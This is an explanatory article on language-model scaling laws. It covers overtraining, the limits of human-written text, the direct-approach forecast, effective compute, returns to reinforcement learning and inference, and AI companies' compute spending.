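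If unfinished checkpoints usually do worse after fine-tuning, an OLMo-1B run finished at 2.3 trillion tokens might have beaten the 3-trillion-token model by even more. But Yano and colleagues' models did better without a cooldown, which suggests the opposite. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and tests, and Yano and colleagues searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model. Without finished OLMo-1B runs of both lengths, it is impossible to tell how much of the original 2–3% difference is due to the extra text.

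### Further pre-training of an overtrained model

Developers also reuse old models by training them on billions of tokens in a new field, or by enlarging them and continuing to train. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, studied both in more than 450 runs, with models of up to 1 billion parameters. They found that the loss after the second stage follows

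L = E + A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁),

where D₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage and D₂ the number in the second. A longer first stage gives the model a lower loss to start from. But it also makes the exponent on D₂ smaller, so each further token helps less. Every tenfold increase in D₁ weakens the exponent by the same amount.

The formula implies that a long first stage eventually becomes a handicap. Collecting the terms that contain D₁ gives D₁^(−α₁ + α₃ ln D₂), and this exponent changes sign when

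D₂ = e^(α₁/α₃).

More initial training lowers the final loss when the amount of second-stage text is below a crossover point, and raises it above that point. Liew and Kato looked for the crossover by training a small enlarged model to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but random variation was too large to show which starting point was better. A larger model did not reach a crossover. In the range they could measure clearly, overtrained models gained less from further pre-training but did not end up worse.

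Liew and Kato doubled a pretrained 0.5-billion-parameter model to 1 billion parameters by copying its layers, then compared it with a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. The enlarged model was ahead at first, but with enough second-stage text, the model trained from scratch overtook it.

A cooldown cannot fully explain this result, because the same formula fitted best when Liew and Kato started the second stage from checkpoints whose learning rate had not yet fallen. The result concerns how quickly a model learns new material rather than how much it forgets, but it is further evidence that the amount of earlier training matters in itself.

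### What this means for bringing out abilities

Many useful abilities, such as following instructions or solving long math problems, become visible only after post-training. Longer pre-training could strengthen such an ability in the base model and still leave the finished model worse at it, if fine-tuning does enough damage. A low score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that an overtrained base model lacked the ability. A fairer test would try several learning rates for fine-tuning and include a checkpoint from before the cooldown. The same problem could affect forecasts like Snell and colleagues', which rely on fine-tuning successive checkpoints of one model.

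Reinforcement learning may depend even more on what a model learned in pre-training. As Qi and colleagues gave a model more passes of reinforcement learning, the share of correct answers kept rising, but after four passes the model began to solve fewer problems within 16 attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and did little to widen the range of problems it could solve.

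Training on text relevant to a particular skill may improve that skill more than training on a larger amount of general text. Qi and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, trained on 160 billion tokens of web text, solved 6% of a set of grade-school math problems after fine-tuning. Adding 42 billion tokens of mathematical text and 8 billion of web text before fine-tuning raised this to 21%. Adding the mathematical text alone gave 19%, so including a little web text helped to prevent forgetting.

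## Forecasts for training runs far larger than today's

A developer with a growing compute budget can avoid overtraining by enlarging the model and the training text together, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, until the text runs out, probably at around 10^28 FLOP. Several forecasts predict which abilities training runs of this size or larger would produce. The best known of them greatly overestimated how much compute AI would need, and by late 2026 the size of a training run had become a poor predictor of the model's abilities.

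### How much text larger budgets need

At 20 tokens per parameter, training takes 120N² FLOP, so a budget of C calls for N = √(C/120) parameters and D = 20N tokens:

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss, corrected law (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion | 0.063 |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 0.042 |
| 10^28 | 9 trillion | 180 trillion | 0.028 |
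| 10^29 | 29 trillion | 580 trillion | 0.018 |
| 10^30 | 91 trillion | 1,800 trillion | 0.012 |

Each tenfold increase in compute needs 3.2 times as much text and removes about a third of the loss that remains reducible.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that public human-written text amounts to about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and already allows for training on the rest several times. Under the Chinchilla rule C = 0.3D², 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, and the ends of the range give 3 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

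Overtraining by a factor of m lowers the budget at which the text runs out to 0.3D²/m. At m = 100, that is 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, for a model with only 150 billion parameters. Leading developers may already be close to this point. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) put frontier models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio and describe training collections with hundreds of trillions of tokens.

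Once the text runs out, extra compute can only go into a larger model or more passes through the same text. Suppose a developer has reached 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP at the Chinchilla ratio and then gets 100 times more compute. By the corrected law, putting all of it into a larger model lowers the loss by 0.010 nats, compared with 0.013 if the developer could also find ten times more text. With 10,000 times more compute, the reductions are 0.012 and 0.019. The shortage of text makes little difference at first, but without new text the loss cannot fall by more than 0.013 nats in total.

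Using text more efficiently would postpone the problem considerably, because the compute budget grows with the square of D. If Kim and colleagues' fivefold saving held at this scale, the same text would support 25 times the compute. But that saving comes from very small experiments, and the corrected Chinchilla law comes from runs two million times smaller than 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP.

### From loss to writing that passes for human

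A loss of 1.84 nats is hard for most people to interpret. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a more intuitive measure, the amount of text an expert must read to tell a model's writing from a person's. The method became known as the direct approach.

The forecasts start from the fact that a model's loss L is the entropy of human text plus the divergence between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The entropy is how unpredictable the text is even to an ideal predictor. If the irreducible loss E equals the entropy, the divergence is L − E. The divergence is also the average evidence, per token of human text, that the model did not write the text.

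An ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities and adds up this evidence token by token. Starting from even odds, a judge who wants to be 90% sure needs about 1.76 nats on average. Human judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they need s times as many tokens:

k ≈ 1.76 × s / (L − E).

Under the corrected law, L − E for Chinchilla is 0.156 nats. An ideal judge would need about 11 tokens to recognise Chinchilla's writing, and a person who is 50 times slower would need about 560.

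To forecast transformative AI, Barnett and Besiroglu chose 15th-to-85th percentile ranges of about 10 to 290 for s and about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for k. The middle values, roughly 53 and 21,000, require L − E to fall to 0.0045 nats. According to the 2022 Chinchilla coefficients, the only ones available at the time, reaching that gap would take about 10^35 FLOP. The easiest combination of values at the ends of the ranges gives 10^25 FLOP, and the hardest gives 10^45. That spread is about as wide as the one they criticised in an earlier forecast based on comparisons with the brain.

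They describe the result as a soft upper bound. If experts cannot distinguish a model's work from a scientist's, the model must be about as capable as the scientist. But a model could be that capable and still work differently, just as a strong Go program can play quite unlike any human. Epoch AI later published an interactive version, with a warning that the output did not represent the authors' overall view of when such AI would arrive.

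The bound assumes that E is the true entropy of text, which no experiment has established. The standard error of E in Besiroglu and colleagues' later fit is 0.03 nats, almost seven times the gap that the forecast needs to resolve. If the fitted E is too high by that amount, a person with s = 53 could recognise the model within about 3,100 tokens, however much compute went into training. Correcting the coefficients also lowers the central estimate from 10^35 to about 3 × 10^32 FLOP. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) calls the approach elegant but points out that the scaling laws behind it have many degrees of freedom.

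### A scientific paper for 10^35 FLOP

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the figure of 10^35 better known in *Will scaling work?* (2023), an essay written as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic argues that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10^35 FLOP and 100,000 times more text than seems to be available. According to a footnote, 10^35 FLOP is the compute needed to produce a paper-length text indistinguishable from a human's, which is the direct approach's criterion.

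The shortage of text follows from the Chinchilla rule, under which training tokens grow with the square root of compute. The largest training runs of the time used around 10^25 FLOP, so a run of 10^35 FLOP would use ten orders of magnitude more compute and need five orders of magnitude more text. Even at the corrected law's 3 × 10^32 FLOP, the run would need about 30,000 trillion tokens, which is 100 times Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of text.

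AI nevertheless later did original research. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives the loss at which OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on a test of reproducing the results of published papers, and had saturated the test fifteen months later. No developer came near 10^35 FLOP. Ten million Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed would need more than 600,000 years to do that many operations.

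This makes Barnett and Besiroglu's upper bound nearly useless for predicting when an ability will arrive, though it does not refute the bound. Their criterion requires a model to match human writing in every statistical detail, including choices of wording that have nothing to do with science, whereas a mathematical proof only has to be correct. The direct approach is also based on text that a model produces in a single pass by imitation, but a model can try many solutions, check its work and revise it.

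Patel's Believer anticipated part of this, arguing that once a model gets a hard task right one time in 100, developers can reward those successes and raise the rate to 10 and then 90 in 100. The Skeptic replied that nobody had shown reinforcement learning adding to a model's underlying abilities. Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right. The Skeptic was right that text would be scarce, but wrong to treat 10^35 FLOP as the compute needed for useful research.

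### What ten times more effective compute buys

Forecasters often combine larger training runs and better methods into one quantity, effective compute. It is the compute an older method would need to match a model trained with a newer one. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute, a run of 10^26 FLOP with that method counts as 10^27 FLOP of effective compute.

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt asks what happens after AI takes over all research at an AI company. His median guess is that effective compute would grow a millionfold in the first year. He suggests one way in which developers could use each tenfold increase:

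| | Per tenfold increase | After a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies running | 3 times | about 1,000 times |
| Speed of each copy | 1.25 times | about 4 times |
| Ability, as a rank within a profession | 20 times better | about 100 million times better |
| Ability, in standard deviations (alternative measure) | 1.2 | 7.2 |

Moving from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement in rank. Greenblatt prefers the last row, because he thinks ranks understate progress beyond the best humans. His estimate starts with 20,000 copies that are each slightly below the best human researchers and work 50 times faster. It ends with 20 million copies that are about six standard deviations above the best humans and work at 200 times human speed.

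His figure of 1.2 standard deviations comes mainly from exams. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the LSAT, a law school admission test, by 0.5 on the SAT, and by 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, so the average gain is roughly 0.7 to 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase, a little below his figure. OpenAI's reasoning models also improved by about one standard deviation on programming and mathematics contests at each step from o1-preview to o1 to o3. Comparisons of human brain size with IQ give higher figures, of 2 to 6 standard deviations, and results from the Go program AlphaGo Zero give 2 to 4.

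The forecast assumes that a relationship measured within the human range continues far beyond it. At 0.7 standard deviations per tenfold increase, a millionfold increase would add about 4 standard deviations, and at 2 per tenfold increase it would add 12. Greenblatt calls the essay speculative and gives the estimate huge error bars. He also expects AI to be far beyond humans at some tasks while only matching them at others. The mathematics of 2026 fits that description, but AI had not taken over all research at any company by the end of that year, so the main forecast remains untested.

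Effective compute also depends on the scale at which it is measured, because some methods help more in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the invented example of a design that saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who compared methods only in small runs would miss most of the gain. Davidson thinks companies probably measure progress every few months at close to their current scale, which would keep this distortion small.

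### Stronger models from similar amounts of compute

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in abilities in recent years.

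According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the limit of 10^26 FLOP includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. A reply to that post notes that the limit applies only to "most" of the 2026 Claude models, so the largest may have used more. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, so the models within the limit used at most 2.6 times as much. By the corrected Chinchilla law, a 2.6-fold increase in compute alone would lower the loss by only 0.012 nats.

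According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic had supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation in California. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, because the higher one could miss capable models. Sam McCandlish, Kaplan's co-author on the 2020 paper, wants regulators to also consider what a model can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research.

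OpenAI's published losses show how far abilities can advance while pre-training barely improves. Pachocki released the losses of 13 base models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists 0.99 nats for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a decline of 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that.

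GPT-5.2 had a similar pre-training loss to GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests, supports this. It began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models.

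The faster fall in 2026 is harder to interpret. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes it as evidence that pre-training still brings gains, but would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP. OpenAI did not publish the FLOP figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods. By the corrected Chinchilla law, a compute-optimal model trained with 10^25 FLOP has only 0.095 nats of reducible loss left, so more compute alone could not lower its loss by 0.156 nats. However, the law describes general text and may not hold for code. The sample was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sharp bend is a measurement artefact.

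Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but nothing in his curve shows why they would appear in that range. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the curve.

### Better methods and better text

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary with what researchers count. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a single scale, estimated that methods become about six times as efficient each year. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute from all sources grows about 15 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, a sixfold gain is about two-thirds of a fifteenfold one, within the 60–80% suggested in *My picture of the present in AI*.

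Patel and Han measured part of this progress directly. They took an openly published training recipe and a text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy tests, not their losses. Over the six years, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so the combined gain was about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

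That is far below sixfold, but Patel and Han left out post-training and unpublished methods, and their largest runs used a ten-millionth of 10^26 FLOP. Many model improvements matter mainly because they make large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable. Careful text selection may also help small models most, since they have little spare capacity.

Patel and Han's result shows a weakness in forecasts that extend one scaling law by many orders of magnitude. The Chinchilla coefficients describe one kind of text and one way of training. If developers improve the text, the whole curve shifts, and a later model can reach a given ability with much less compute than the old curve predicts. But the improvement may not continue at the same rate. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text, and if it is a poor substitute for new human text, the largest source of gains in their experiment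 could run out.

### Returns to reinforcement learning and longer answers

Since 2024, developers have also used compute for reinforcement learning, and for inference so that the finished model can reason for longer. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more compute. A later chart that includes o3 shows a similar slope.

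Epoch AI has estimated that 1,000 times more inference compute has about the same effect as 100 times more pre-training compute, which is roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, the same improvement would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

Such poor returns were acceptable at first because developers spent so little on reinforcement learning:

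| Reinforcement-learning compute, relative to pre-training | Total training compute, relative to pre-training |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 2 |
| 1,000% | 11 |

Raising reinforcement learning compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases the total by only 9%, but raising it from 100% to 1,000% multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached 100%.

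The charts are weak evidence about how well the models reason, because sampling more answers until one is correct also produces a nearly straight line over part of a logarithmic chart. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord guesses that o1 did better than this brute-force method, but says that OpenAI's published data are not enough to tell.

Controlled experiments suggest that the training recipe matters as much as the amount of compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing recipes. Scores followed an S-shaped curve up to a ceiling. Some choices raised the ceiling, while others only changed how quickly a model approached it. With a stable recipe, the team could predict the result of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from shorter training.

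A calculation that assumes a fixed training recipe can therefore correctly estimate the resources needed to scale it up but still be too pessimistic about progress. Anthropic's statement is consistent with this, since most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, even including reinforcement learning.

### Where the extra compute goes

Spending on compute has kept growing quickly. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has tripled each year.

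A single training run accounts for little of Anthropic's spending on compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $110 million, assuming an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed. That is 0.3% of the company's current annual compute spending. The rest pays for serving users, other training runs and experiments.

Experiments link compute to algorithmic progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

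(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is less than half once one counts the extra compute that Anthropic bought for experiments. In one model of research progress, ten times more research compute with the same labour would make progress 2.8 times as fast. The model's exponents are assumptions, but if it is roughly right, a company can use more compute to develop better models without making any single training run larger.

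If the largest training runs grew at the same rate as Anthropic's spending, they would go from 10^26 FLOP to 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP in about four years. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of that size would use all of Epoch AI's estimated stock of text. It would cost about $30 billion at the price assumed above.
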